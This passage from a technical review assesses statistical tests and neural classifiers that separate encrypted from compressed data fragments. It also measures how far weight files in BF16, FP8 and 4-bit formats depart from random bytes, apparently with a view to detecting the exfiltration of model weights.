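The test statistic grows when some bits are predictable from their neighbours, even if every byte value is equally common. The length of the data limits $m$, the number of preceding bits the test can use. For an 8 KB fragment, $m$ should be at most 10, so the test can't detect a pattern that spans several bytes.

### How HEDGE decides

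Casino and colleagues first compute chi-square for a set of encrypted fragments and record its average and standard deviation. They use no compressed data at this stage, so the method requires no assumptions about what compressed data looks like. Both values are already known from theory, so a defender could skip this training.

HEDGE then accepts a fragment as encrypted only if it meets three conditions. First, its chi-square must lie within a band around the average. The band extends one standard deviation to each side in the basic version, and a gain factor $\gamma$ adjusts its width. Second, the result must fall between the 1st and 99th percentiles for random data, which excludes counts that are too even or too uneven. Third, the fragment must pass all three NIST tests. HEDGE labels everything else "compressed", and because one failure is enough for that label, it can often stop after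 chi-square.

That label really means "not random", so an unencrypted weight file with a measurable entropy shortfall would get it too.

Casino and colleagues collected equal numbers of images, PDFs, text files, MP3s, videos and programs. They made ten versions of each file: six encrypted, with AES and Camellia at three key lengths each, and four compressed, with ZIP, RAR, BZIP2 and GZIP. They cut these into fixed-length fragments, with about 1 GB of data for each length, and balanced the data so that half of the fragments were encrypted. They used a tenth of the data to set the thresholds, tested on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with new random selections. The data included no model weights and no files compressed with 7-Zip, the compressor on which the randomness tests had failed in the trials by Penrose and colleagues.

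The best results came with $\gamma = 2$, where accuracy rose from 68.7% at 1 KB to 94.7% at 64 KB. The rates of the two kinds of error differ widely, which the accuracy figures don't show. Casino and colleagues report each outcome as a percentage of all fragments, so doubling their figures gives the error rate within each half.

| Fragment length | Accuracy | Compressed fragments that pass as encrypted | Encrypted fragments that fail |
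|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 68.7% | 56.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 KB | 75.5% | 42.4% | 6.6% |
| 4 KB | 81.7% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| 8 KB | 86.2% | 21.0% | 6.6% |
| 16 KB | 89.9% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| 32 KB | 92.8% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 64 KB | 94.7% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

At 1 KB, more than half of the compressed fragments pass as encrypted, so a pass is weak evidence of encryption. A fail is much stronger evidence against it, since only about one in fifteen encrypted fragments fails.

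The failure rate for encrypted fragments hardly changes with length because the thresholds set it. The percentile condition rejects 2% of truly random fragments by design, and each of the three NIST tests normally rejects another 1%. Longer fragments don't lower these percentages, but they do make compressed fragments less likely to pass.

A stricter setting doesn't solve the problem at short lengths. At 1 KB with $\gamma = 0.1$, only 29% of compressed fragments pass, but 47% of encrypted ones now fail, and overall accuracy drops to 62.4%. At 64 KB, the same setting cuts the share of compressed fragments that pass from 4.2% to 2.0%, while 46% of encrypted ones fail.

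Results also depend on the type of file compressed. HEDGE recognised every 64 KB fragment of compressed programs and text, but more often misclassified compressed PDFs and MP3s as encrypted. MP3 files are already compressed, so a zip program can shrink them little further. Compressed text became hard to recognise in fragments smaller than 4 KB. For encrypted data, the original file type made no difference, as expected with a sound cipher.

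### Packets are shorter than the best results require

HEDGE is meant for single packets, because Casino and colleagues assume that the observer can't tell whether two packets belong to the same message. But an ordinary Ethernet packet carries less than 1.5 KB, which puts it between the first two rows of the table, where 42% to 56% of compressed fragments are misclassified as encrypted. Some data centres internally use packets of about 9 KB, which would raise accuracy to around 86%. The 94.7% figure is for 64 KB of data, slightly more than the largest packet that IPv4 normally allows.

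To get results like those at 64 KB, a defender has to reassemble the stream by putting the packets of one connection back in order. A decrypting proxy does this anyway, so the requirement mainly affects sensors that sample packets as they go by. Such a sensor could combine its results for many packets if it tracked which connection each belonged to, but HEDGE's own assumptions exclude this.

### An independent retest

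In *EnCoD* (2020), which presents a neural network of the same name, De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues first retested the older statistical methods on a common dataset. It held 200 million fragments of eight types, covering encrypted data, general archives, images, audio and PDFs. A later version doubled the dataset and added office documents, five video formats and two more compressors, bzip2 and xz. For each fragment length from 512 bytes to 8 KB, the team ran the statistical tests on 10,000 compressed and 10,000 encrypted fragments.

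One laboratory trial compared chi-square alone, the NIST suite and HEDGE. For chi-square, the researchers used the thresholds from the HEDGE paper. For the NIST suite, they ran every test that the fragment length allowed and took a majority vote. They rebuilt HEDGE from its published description.

Chi-square scored poorly at every fragment length. HEDGE improved with longer fragments, but in the larger study De Gaspari and colleagues found it about ten percentage points less accurate than their network at every length. The network reached about 92% at 8 KB, so HEDGE must have reached about 82%, below the 86.2% that Casino and colleagues had measured at that length. The NIST suite matched the network's accuracy at 8 KB but was less accurate on shorter fragments.

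Much of the apparent fall from HEDGE's best figure comes from fragment length, because HEDGE scored 94.7% at 64 KB and the retest stopped at 8 KB. The choice of files probably explains some of the rest. Casino and colleagues used four general-purpose compressors on many kinds of input. De Gaspari and colleagues used Wikipedia text for the archive formats, and HEDGE had already performed poorly on short fragments of compressed text. They also included the newer video formats H.264 and H.265, which were hard to separate from ciphertext even with their own network.

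The thresholds may also have affected the result. If the rebuilt version kept the basic band of one standard deviation, about a third of encrypted fragments would fail, whatever their length. Accuracy on a balanced test could then not exceed about 84%, even if the method recognised all the compressed data, and the 82% would be consistent with that limit.

The majority vote put the NIST suite at a disadvantage on short fragments. A compressed fragment with one telltale weakness might fail two tests but pass the rest, and so be classified as encrypted. Requiring a pass on every test, as HEDGE does with its three, would wrongly reject some encrypted fragments. If 15 independent tests each reject 1% of random data, 14% of encrypted fragments fail at least one.

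At 2 KB, the results varied widely between formats, but HEDGE beat chi-square on all of them. The NIST suite did slightly worse than chi-square on most formats but much better on PNG and MP3, which are usually easy to recognise. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute this to the suite's wider range of tests, which also cover runs and repeated sequences. On PDFs, both the NIST suite and HEDGE outperformed the neural network.

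All the methods failed on xz. Their accuracy on 2 KB fragments was about 50%, the same as guessing when half of the fragments are encrypted. The xz program uses the Lempel–Ziv–Markov algorithm, as 7-Zip does by default. Two teams, working years apart with different documents and tests, found this algorithm's output practically indistinguishable from ciphertext on short fragments. De Gaspari and colleagues therefore left xz out of their combined accuracy figures, which cover only the formats that at least one method could recognise.

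They also timed the tests. The NIST suite took 0.1 seconds per fragment and HEDGE took 0.44 seconds, although Casino and colleagues had presented HEDGE as efficient enough for real-time use. A 1 TB transfer at 10 Mbit/s delivers about 150 fragments of 8 KB every second, so testing all of them with that version of HEDGE would occupy 67 processors. Better software could surely reduce this number, since chi-square needs only a count of each byte value. A defender could also test a random sample, which is how Casino and colleagues intended HEDGE to work.

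De Gaspari and colleagues advise against using any one of these methods, including their own, to decide automatically whether to block a connection. They recommend using the result as one feature among several in a larger system.

### The figure of hundreds of kilobytes

In *Steal This Movie* (2013), Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used chi-square to distinguish encrypted data from compressed film and music on streaming services. They appear to have needed far more data than any of the other trials. Casino and colleagues later put the amount at more than 380 KB, but De Gaspari and colleagues put it at 800 KB.

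In the original paper's passage on the test, Wang and colleagues give three figures, none of them 380 KB. They first cite a rule from the computer scientist Donald Knuth that each category should have an expected count of at least five, which they calculate requires 320 KB. They then report from their own measurements that the test needs 800 KB to avoid mistaking random data for non-random, and 3,800 bytes to avoid mistaking media data for random. The figure that De Gaspari and colleagues quote is in the paper, but it applies to only one of these two errors.

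The 320 KB minimum looks like a mistake. The rule requires an expected count of five for each of the 256 byte values, which takes 1,280 bytes. Multiplying by 256 again gives 327,680 bytes, exactly 320 KB, so Wang and colleagues may have counted the categories twice. Fragments of 512 bytes or 1 KB still fall below the correct minimum, and the usual chi-square tables are less reliable for them.

There is no obvious theoretical reason for the 800 KB either. The average chi-square of random bytes is the same at every length, so a threshold that works for a long random sample should also work for a short one. The 3,800 bytes are easier to explain, because they are close to the roughly 3,400 bytes that chi-square should need for typical JPEG data.

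Even if 800 KB were necessary, the requirement would matter only to someone limited to packets or disk sectors, because a decrypting proxy receives that much in less than a second at 10 Mbit/s.

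## Laboratory trials of learned classifiers

A statistical test measures a departure from randomness that somebody chose in advance. A learned classifier is a program adjusted automatically to separate labelled examples, so nobody has to specify how compressed data differ from ciphertext. This helps if a compressor leaves the same pattern in many files, but the result also depends on which files were in the training data.

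### Early results on single packets

In *Detecting Compressed Cleartext Traffic from Consumer Internet of Things Devices*, Hahn, Apthorpe and Feamster (2018) tested three learned classifiers on single packets, hoping to help consumer advocates find household devices that compress private data without encrypting it. They compressed 100 files with five programs, including 7-Zip, and encrypted another 100 with AES, Blowfish or RC5. They sent the files over a local connection and recorded 16,796 packets of 1,024 bytes, half of them encrypted.

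One k-nearest-neighbours classifier calculated chi-square for each quarter of a packet, found the nine training packets with the most similar values and took a weighted vote of their labels. It classified 60.0% of packets correctly. It labelled 58.5% of compressed packets as encrypted, but 21.5% of encrypted packets as compressed.

The other two classifiers were neural networks that took the raw bytes as input. One was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer before, and it reached only 54.1%. Its first layer alone had about 262,000 adjustable weights, far more than the number of packets, and the network had to learn a pattern separately for each position in the packet. The other was a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the data and so can recognise a short pattern wherever it occurs. With filters 16 bytes wide, it reached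 66.9%.

Hahn and colleagues considered even this result too weak for real-world use. Both neural networks overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training packets that did not recur in the test packets, and the researchers expected more data to help. HEDGE later scored slightly higher on 1 KB fragments of other files, without training on any compressed data.

The study also rejects entropy cut-offs, but the figures it bases this on are doubtful. It reports an average entropy of 1.149 for compressed data and 1.154 for encrypted data, each with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Random packets of 1,024 bytes should average about 7.8 bits per byte, with a standard deviation below 0.02. A difference in units would not explain such a wide spread for ciphertext.

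### A neural network trained on byte counts

De Gaspari and colleagues had far more data for their neural network, EnCoD. Its input is a histogram of how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in a fragment. Unlike the chi-square test, a neural network can give each value a different weight and respond to combinations of values.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each compressed format and fragment length. Each has four fully connected layers, with 256, 256, 64 and 2 units, and the last layer gives the probabilities that a fragment is encrypted or in the compressed format. For each classifier, they split three million encrypted fragments and three million compressed ones into 85% for training, 5% for tuning and 10% for testing. A five-layer version handles all the formats and also identifies which one a compressed fragment is in.

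The extended dataset contains 400 million fragments of 16 types (ciphertext and 15 compressed formats) in five lengths. De Gaspari and colleagues also state that they sampled one million fragments for each combination of type and length, but that would total only 80 million and be too few to train the classifiers as described. The 2020 version gives five million per combination, which does total 400 million, so the one-million figure is probably an error.

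For the overall results, the researchers used the five-layer version and merged all its compressed labels into one. Accuracy was about 82% at 512 bytes, 90% at 2 KB and 92% at 8 KB. The 2020 version, which covered seven compressed formats instead of fourteen, reached 86% at 512 bytes. Accuracy at naming the format of a 2 KB fragment was 90% in the 2020 version and 83% in the later one. These figures are averages over the chosen formats, so they depend on which formats are included.

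For the overall test, De Gaspari and colleagues describe the five-layer version's data as a mix of file types but don't give the share of ciphertext. If ciphertext had been as common as each of the fourteen compressed formats, a program that always answered "compressed" would have scored 93%. But they presumably balanced EnCoD's test data, because they compared it with statistical tests that they had run on equal numbers of compressed and encrypted fragments.

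In a further test, another neural network, trained to preserve as much of the histogram as possible, condensed the 256 byte frequencies to 128 or 64 numbers before classification. This lowered average accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. The useful differences therefore seem to be small and spread over many byte values, since a summary that keeps the histogram's main features loses some of them.

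EnCoD is fast enough to examine live traffic. It takes 0.46 milliseconds per fragment, about a thousandth of the time HEDGE took in the same trial. At that speed, one processor could classify every 8 KB fragment on a 140 Mbit/s connection, and graphics processors could handle many fragments in parallel.

### Results by format

The classifiers for individual formats did best on files made by particular applications, such as JPEG, MP3 and PDF, with accuracy of up to 100% at 8 KB. For zip and gzip, accuracy at that size was up to 94%. At 2 KB, the neural networks outperformed the statistical tests most clearly on zip, gzip, rar and bzip2. Deviations from a uniform distribution are small in these formats but apparently consistent enough to learn.

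EnCoD performed worst on video when classifying fragments by format. It labelled a sizeable share of video fragments as encrypted, presumably because of H.264 and H.265 compression. Companies transfer a lot of video, so a detector with this weakness could raise many false alarms.

The xz format was even harder to classify. Accuracy stayed near 50% for fragments of up to 2 KB and rose to about 70% at 8 KB. De Gaspari and colleagues call the 8 KB result reliable, but the classifier mislabels about three in ten fragments of that size. The recompression test by Penrose and colleagues works out to about 64% accuracy on 8 KB fragments of 7-Zip output, if encrypted and compressed fragments count equally. Output from this family of compressors therefore seems to retain a little structure, which shows up only in longer fragments.

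A likely reason is that xz uses a form of arithmetic coding instead of zip's Huffman codes. It also updates its probabilities after every symbol, whereas zip keeps the same code table for a whole block of data. Any remaining bias is smaller and keeps changing, so a classifier has less of a fixed pattern to learn.

The overall figures exclude xz, which raises them only slightly. If xz were included as one of 15 equally common formats, the 92% accuracy at 8 KB would fall by about 1.5 percentage points. But formats aren't equally common in real traffic, and on a server that mainly sends xz archives, accuracy would be close to 70%.

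### What the order of bytes adds

The order of the bytes, which a histogram leaves out, identifies some formats. In the compressed part of a JPEG image, the encoder inserts a 0 after every byte with the value 255, so that programs don't mistake it for a marker. A random fragment of 512 bytes contains the value 255 about twice, and the chance that a 0 follows both times is 1 in 65,536. In a histogram, this rule adds only about two zeros, which chance could easily produce.

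Mittal, Korus and Memon (2019), in *FiFTy*, trained a convolutional network on bytes in their original order. The network turns each byte into a list of 32 or 64 learned numbers, then slides filters along the sequence. The dataset had 102,400 blocks of each of 75 file types, but no encrypted class. When the network only had to separate JPEG from the other 74 types, it was right 99.0% of the time on 512-byte blocks.

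Naming the exact type is much harder, since guessing would succeed only 1.3% of the time. Mittal and colleagues compared their network with three classifiers that use precomputed features, including Sceadan, an older tool that counts single bytes and pairs of neighbouring bytes. In *ByteNet*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) later used the same dataset for a method based on image recognition.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy at 512 bytes | Accuracy at 4,096 bytes |
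|---|---|---|
| 14 summary statistics, including entropy | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| Counts of bytes and byte pairs (Sceadan) | 57.3% | 69.0% |
| Counts of byte pairs, in a neural network | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| Bytes in order (FiFTy) | 65.6% | 77.5% |
| Bytes in order, with bit-shifted copies (ByteNet) | 73.2% | 82.1% |

All the methods that use byte order improve with longer fragments, but those based on summary statistics hardly do. Pairs of neighbouring bytes account for most of FiFTy's advantage, since using the full sequence added only one or two percentage points. None of the classifiers used single-byte frequencies alone, as EnCoD does, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much byte order adds to a histogram. Some errors are unavoidable. For example, the dataset labels zip, jar and apk as different types, although jar and apk files are zip archives.

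ByteNet addresses another weakness of byte-based methods. Many compressors write codes of varying length, so a code often starts in the middle of a byte. Liu and colleagues made seven copies of each fragment, each shifted one bit further than the last, and arranged them with the original as a greyscale image for an image-recognition network. ByteNet's accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher than FiFTy's at 512 bytes and 4.6 points higher at 4,096. The 512-byte version has about 30 million adjustable weights, compared with fewer than 300,000 in FiFTy, so part of the gain may come from its size. Most of the remaining errors involve archives and published documents such as PDFs and e-books, which often contain compressed data of other types.

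Liu and colleagues tested only unencrypted files. They suggest their model might also learn useful features from encrypted files, because encryption leaves the contents of a file unchanged. This can't work with a sound cipher, because the ciphertext reveals nothing about the contents.

Recognising a fragment as JPEG also rules out ciphertext, so the order of bytes should help to separate some compressed formats from encryption. It is harder to say whether byte order would help with xz, because FiFTy and ByteNet had no encrypted class that xz could be mistaken for. The convolutional network of Hahn and colleagues had an encrypted class, and its compressed data included 7-Zip files, but it had too few packets for a fair trial.

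### Partly encrypted files

Some ransomware encrypts only parts of each file, which leaves a mixture of ciphertext and ordinary data. Ineza and colleagues used such files to study what happens when a detector's input belongs to neither of the classes it was designed for. If a share $\alpha$ of the file is encrypted, and $P(b)$ was the original frequency of byte value $b$, the new frequency is

$$P_\alpha(b)=\frac{\alpha}{256}+(1-\alpha)P(b)$$

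Every deviation from 1/256 shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$. The entropy shortfall depends on the squares of these deviations, and Ineza and colleagues derive an upper limit for it:

$$D(\alpha)\le\frac{256}{\ln 2}\,(1-\alpha)^2\sum_b\delta_b^2$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the original deviation of value $b$. When the deviations are small, the actual shortfall is about half this limit. A detector that needs a shortfall above some threshold to find leftover structure can't find it once the limit is below that threshold.

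The sum of squares varies more than 2,000-fold between file types, so the same threshold has very different effects. With a threshold of 0.01 bits per byte, the formula rules out detecting leftover structure once about 43% of a typical PNG image is encrypted, compared with 67% for MP4 video and 98.8% for old Excel files. Ineza and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one type doesn't transfer cleanly to another. Their limit applies to byte counts for a whole file, so a detector can do better by examining pieces separately or by using byte order.

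They then trained image-recognition networks on histograms arranged as 16 × 16 pixel images. A network trained only on untouched and fully encrypted files separated the two perfectly. Its average accuracy on partly encrypted files was 61.5%, and it did no better than guessing when only 10% of a file was encrypted. Adding partly encrypted files to the training data raised the average to 84.4%. Accuracy rose to 96.5% when they divided each file into 10 KB chunks and classified every chunk, because the ciphertext was no longer averaged with the rest of the file.

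The chunk-based method flags a file when the share of chunks labelled "encrypted" exceeds a threshold. Ineza and colleagues set a separate threshold for each file type because the network labels more chunks as encrypted in compressed formats, even when nobody has attacked the file. A defender using this method must therefore already know the file type and have clean examples of it. The results for five of the eleven types show how accuracy depends on the encrypted share.

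| File type | 10% encrypted | 25% encrypted | 50% encrypted | 100% encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOCX | 73.5% | 82.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| PPT | 84.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| PDF | 88.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| XLS | 91.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| JPG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DOCX files are zip archives, and Ineza and colleagues suggest that this compression makes a small encrypted part hard to notice. JPEG images are also compressed, but at 10 KB their typical entropy shortfall raises chi-square by about 15 standard deviations, so the perfect score is plausible.

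The PDF results suggest a high false-alarm rate. Accuracy is 93% whether a quarter of the file or all of it is encrypted, even though fully encrypted PDFs should be the easiest to recognise. The errors are therefore probably unencrypted PDFs flagged by mistake. In that case, if half of the test files were unencrypted, the method wrongly flagged about 14% of the unencrypted PDFs and about 12% of the unencrypted XLS files. These rates matter more than the 96.5% average accuracy to a company that sends out many documents.

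### Whether the results would hold on other data

The laboratory datasets contain many fragments but often draw them from few sources. De Gaspari and colleagues made all their general-purpose archives from Wikipedia text, for which zip should build similar code tables. EnCoD may therefore have learned to recognize zipped English prose, and may do worse on zipped program code or scientific data. All the video came from a single clip, which the researchers re-encoded in four other formats, so those results are weak evidence about other footage.

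They also split the data at random by fragment, not by file, so fragments of the same document or video could appear in both the training and the test data. The classifier could then benefit from features that only that file has. Some test fragments may have been copies of training fragments. The 2020 version drew its PDF data from 1,000 research papers. Three million different 8 KB fragments would take up 24.6 GB, or about 25 MB per paper, much more than a typical paper contains.

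Copies probably didn't inflate the results much. Each format's classifier has only about 148,000 adjustable weights, too few to memorise millions of fragments, and PDF was the only format on which older statistical tests beat it. Shared sources are a more serious concern, because even a small neural network can learn patterns specific to one video encoder or one kind of text.

FiFTy has a similar weakness, because Mittal and colleagues shuffled their blocks before dividing them into training and test sets. In *Scalpel3*, Waguespack, Goodwin and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on fragment classification and found that researchers usually test classifiers in isolation, on shuffled blocks with known labels. A stricter trial would put all the data from any one source in either the training set or the test set.

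It would also leave whole compressors out of the training data, because a defender can't expect to have examples of every format. None of these trials did so. EnCoD's dataset, for instance, lacks Zstandard, a widely used compressor. Training on other formats may not be enough, since De Gaspari and colleagues found that archives differ considerably between formats even when the underlying compression method is the same. The drop from 100% to 61.5% in the ransomware study also shows that a classifier can do badly on data unlike its training examples, though there the difference was partial encryption, not a new compressor.

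Model weights are another kind of unfamiliar data, as none of the trials included weight files. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) describes a classifier from the security company CrowdStrike that recognises source code and other text files, partly so that a company can block uploads of its code. It labels a file "unknown" if no known type reaches a probability of 50%. A weight detector could do the same, although neural networks sometimes assign high probabilities to the wrong label when the data are unfamiliar.

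Combining the results for many fragments wouldn't necessarily correct such errors. If each result were right 92% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 fragments would almost never be wrong. But fragments of one file share a format, and a classifier that mistakes a format for ciphertext tends to do so throughout the file. The ransomware study set separate thresholds because of this problem. Testing on equal numbers of encrypted and compressed examples hides the problem further, because an average over balanced classes doesn't show how often the detector would flag the files that a particular company sends.

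De Gaspari and colleagues advise against letting any one method block traffic automatically, and these weaknesses support that advice. The researchers also suspect that any classifier based only on byte frequencies has a built-in limit on its accuracy. Waguespack and colleagues combine classifiers with structural checks in Scalpel3, a tool for recovering deleted files. The tool can use a classifier's confidence to choose which blocks to try first, and it checks the recovered file's internal structure to determine whether the file is valid.

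## What measurements of weight files show

None of the classifier trials included model weights, but engineers who want to store and load models more efficiently have measured how much information weight files contain. Their results show that most weight files do not look like ciphertext, contrary to a common premise. In most formats, even quantised ones, some byte values occur so much more often than others that a 512-byte fragment is enough to rule out encryption. Weights come close to random only when software rounds them to 4 bits in very small blocks or compresses them losslessly with a coder designed for them.

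### How BF16 stores a weight

BF16 is the usual 16-bit format for language models. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, surveyed the public language models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and found that BF16 takes up more storage there than any other number format. It divides 16 bits into a sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits $e$ and seven fraction bits $f$, which together represent the number

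$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1+\frac{f}{128}\right)$$

The exponent gives the two powers of two that the number lies between, and the fraction gives its position between them. For example, 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, so the exponent field holds 123. The remaining 0.6 is rounded to 77/128, so the stored value is about 0.1001.

Eight exponent bits can represent 256 values, but weights use only about 40 of them. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exponent has about 2.6 bits of entropy, while the sign and the fraction have nearly as much entropy as their eight bits allow. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three language models, where the seven most common exponents cover more than 95% of the weights.

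The exponents cluster because weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, and most numbers on a bell curve are within a few doublings of each other in size. About 57% are between half and twice the standard deviation in size, a range that takes only two exponents if the standard deviation is a power of two. Multiplying all the weights by a constant shifts the exponents but barely changes their spread. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that an ideal bell curve rounded to BF16 has 2.545 bits of entropy in the exponent and 10.464 bits in the whole 16-bit number.

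### The bytes of a BF16 file

A BF16 file stores each weight in two bytes. One byte holds the sign and the first seven exponent bits, and the other holds the last exponent bit and the fraction. The file therefore alternates between a byte that takes only a few values and a byte that looks almost random.

Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is plausible for a language model. In 25,600 bytes of such a file, the byte values 60 and 188 each occur about 3,750 times, 59 and 187 about 1,500 times, and 61 and 189 about 800 times. Nearly all the other values occur between 35 and 75 times, whereas in ciphertext every value would occur about 100 times. The values 60 and 188 come from positive and negative weights, respectively, between about 0.008 and 0.031 in size. The byte entropy of the whole file is 6.2 bits per byte, 1.8 below the maximum of 8.

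Measurements closely match this estimate. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) used the general-purpose program zstd to compress a BF16 version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to 77.7% of its original size, or 6.2 bits per byte.

Their own compressor, ZipNN, does better because it puts the exponents in one stream and the signs and fractions in another. It then applies Huffman coding without looking for repeated strings. Most of the figures below come from 1 GB from the middle of each model. FP16 is an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

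| Model | Format | Compressed size | First byte group (with the exponent) | Other byte groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | BF16 | 66.4% | 32.8% | 100% |
| BLOOM | BF16 | 67.4% | 34.8% | 100% |
| Mistral | BF16 | 66.3% | 32.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | BF16 | 66.4% | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| CapybaraHermes-Mistral | FP16 | 84.4% | 68.8% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | FP16 | 66.6% | 64.2% | 69.0% |
| OLMo | FP32 | 83.1% | 32.5% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

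The BF16 models come from different developers but shrink by almost exactly the same amount, because their exponents have nearly the same distribution. When Hershcovitch and colleagues randomly shuffled a model's weights, the exponents compressed almost as well as before, so the order of the weights has almost no usable pattern. A detector can still use the order of the bytes by counting bytes at odd and even positions separately, which raises the average shortfall from 1.8 to about 2.7 bits per byte.

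Llama 2 13B compresses better than the other FP16 model, probably because it was converted from BF16. BF16 has three fewer fraction bits than FP16, so after conversion the last three bits of almost every weight are zero. In *Huff-LLM*, Yubeaton, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an FP16 copy of Llama 3 8B. The two bytes of each weight in that copy have 5.54 and 5.03 bits of entropy out of a possible 8, so neither looks random.

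### Eight-bit weights

An FP8 weight fills one byte. The E4M3 format has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so every byte of the file contains an exponent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Huffman coding to these exponents in *To Compress or Not?*, reducing the memory needed for five language models by 9.8% to 14.8% and for one video model by 26.9%.

The lowest figure, for Qwen3-8B, seems to include parts of the model that stay at 16 bits. The FP8 part alone shrank by 13%, from 6.47 GB to 5.61 GB. By the same calculation, the FP8 weights of all five language models shrank by 13% to 15%.

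Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, report a similar result for an FP8 version of Llama 3 70B, which shrank to 83% of its original size. Their detailed results don't support their statement that FP8 tensors shrink to between 55% and 70%.

Published figures differ more for INT8, which stores each weight as a whole number. Shah, Li and Park (2025), in *QStore*, reduced the size of INT8 weights by at most 12% with Huffman coding. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, measured 4 to 5 bits of entropy per 8-bit weight in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, which would allow a reduction of 38% to 50%.

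### Why studies disagree about 4-bit weights

The disagreement is even larger at 4 bits. Tan and colleagues found only 0.6 to 1.0 bits of entropy in an INT4 weight, and similarly large gaps between entropy and storage size in FP4, a 4-bit format with a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. Heilper and Singer, however, found that the bits of FP4 weights looked "close to uniformly random" and did not compress. Hershcovitch and colleagues obtained results in between. Models quantised with GPTQ and AWQ shrank to between 85% and 91% of their original size, while models in GGUF, a common file format for quantised models, did not shrink.

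The number of weights that share a scale explains most of this, because the largest weight in the group determines the scale. If a whole tensor shares one scale, a few extreme weights can make the scale so large that nearly all the other weights round to zero. If each small block has its own scale, the largest weight in a block isn't much larger than the rest, so the rounded values spread over the whole range.

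The effect is easy to calculate for normally distributed weights rounded to whole numbers from −7 to 7. In the first row, the largest weight in the tensor is an outlier at 20 standard deviations. In the other rows, it is the typical maximum for that many weights.

| Weights sharing a scale | Largest weight, in standard deviations | Weights rounded to zero | Entropy of a 4-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
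| Whole tensor with outliers | 20 | 85% | 0.8 bits |
| Row of 4,096 | 3.8 | 21% | 3.0 bits |
| Group of 128 | 2.8 | 16% | 3.4 bits |
| Block of 32 | 2.3 | 13% | 3.6 bits |

Tan and colleagues don't say how they scaled their plain INT4 and INT8 weights, but one scale per tensor would explain both results. An outlier at 20 standard deviations gives 0.8 bits per weight for INT4 and 4.7 for INT8, both within the ranges they measured. One scale per row gives about 7.1 bits for INT8, a reduction of 11%, close to the figure in *QStore*. A model with 85% of its weights crudely rounded to zero would probably work badly, so the most extreme INT4 figures are a poor guide to files anyone would want to steal.

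The studies largely agree on widely used formats. Tan and colleagues found that AWQ and SmoothQuant, a similar 8-bit method, store 1.1 to 1.3 times as many bits as their entropy requires, which corresponds to compressing to 77% to 91% of their original size. Hershcovitch and colleagues measured 85% to 91% for GPTQ and AWQ. The calculation gives 85% for groups of 128, a common choice with both methods.

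Geens, Haepers and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of scaling in models that control robots, in *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models*. With one scale per row, 56% of the 3-bit weights in one model rounded to zero, and the weights compressed well. The weights barely compressed in NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of FP4, which gives each block of 16 weights its own scale.

NVFP4 is the hardest case for a byte test. Its levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. They are closer together near zero, where most weights lie, so they occur almost equally often. For weights that follow a bell curve, the 4-bit codes have an entropy of 3.9 to 3.97 bits, depending on whether the software uses both of the format's codes for zero. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the redundancy in BF16's 8-bit exponent field disappears once software converts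 the weights to a fixed low-bit format. The remaining redundancy comes from any unevenness in how often the codes occur, and small blocks remove most of that.

The scales still show a pattern. In NVFP4, they add 8 bits to every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight, according to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats. MXFP4 needs only 4.25 because its blocks have 32 weights. In an NVFP4 copy of the language model DeepSeek-R1, Heilper and Singer found 39 GB of scales in a 395 GB file. Compression reduced the scales to 56% of their size, but it reduced the whole file by only about 4%.

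The GGUF result remains unclear. Many GGUF variants give each block of 32 weights its own scale, which should let a compressor save 5% to 10%. Hershcovitch and colleagues report their result in one sentence, without naming the models or their precision. Those variants may round weights more evenly than the calculation assumes, or the compressor may have skipped a small saving, as some compressors do.

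### How large a fragment a test needs

These compressed sizes give a minimum for each file's entropy shortfall. A Huffman code for single bytes can't use fewer bits than the byte entropy, so if it shrinks a file to a fraction $r$ of its size, the average shortfall is at least $8(1-r)$ bits per byte. By the earlier formula, chi-square reaches five standard deviations after about 81 bytes divided by the shortfall.

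| Data | Compressed size | Shortfall, bits per byte | Bytes needed for five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 file as stored | 77.7% | 1.8 | about 50 |
| FP8 language models | 85–87% | 1.1–1.2 | 70–80 |
| INT8, one scale per row | 88% at best | up to 1.0 | 85 or more |
| GPTQ and AWQ models | 85–91% | 0.7–1.2 | 70–110 |
| NVFP4 scales | 56% | 3.5 | about 25 |
| NVFP4 weights without scales | about 100% | 0.07–0.2 (calculated) | 700–1,300 |

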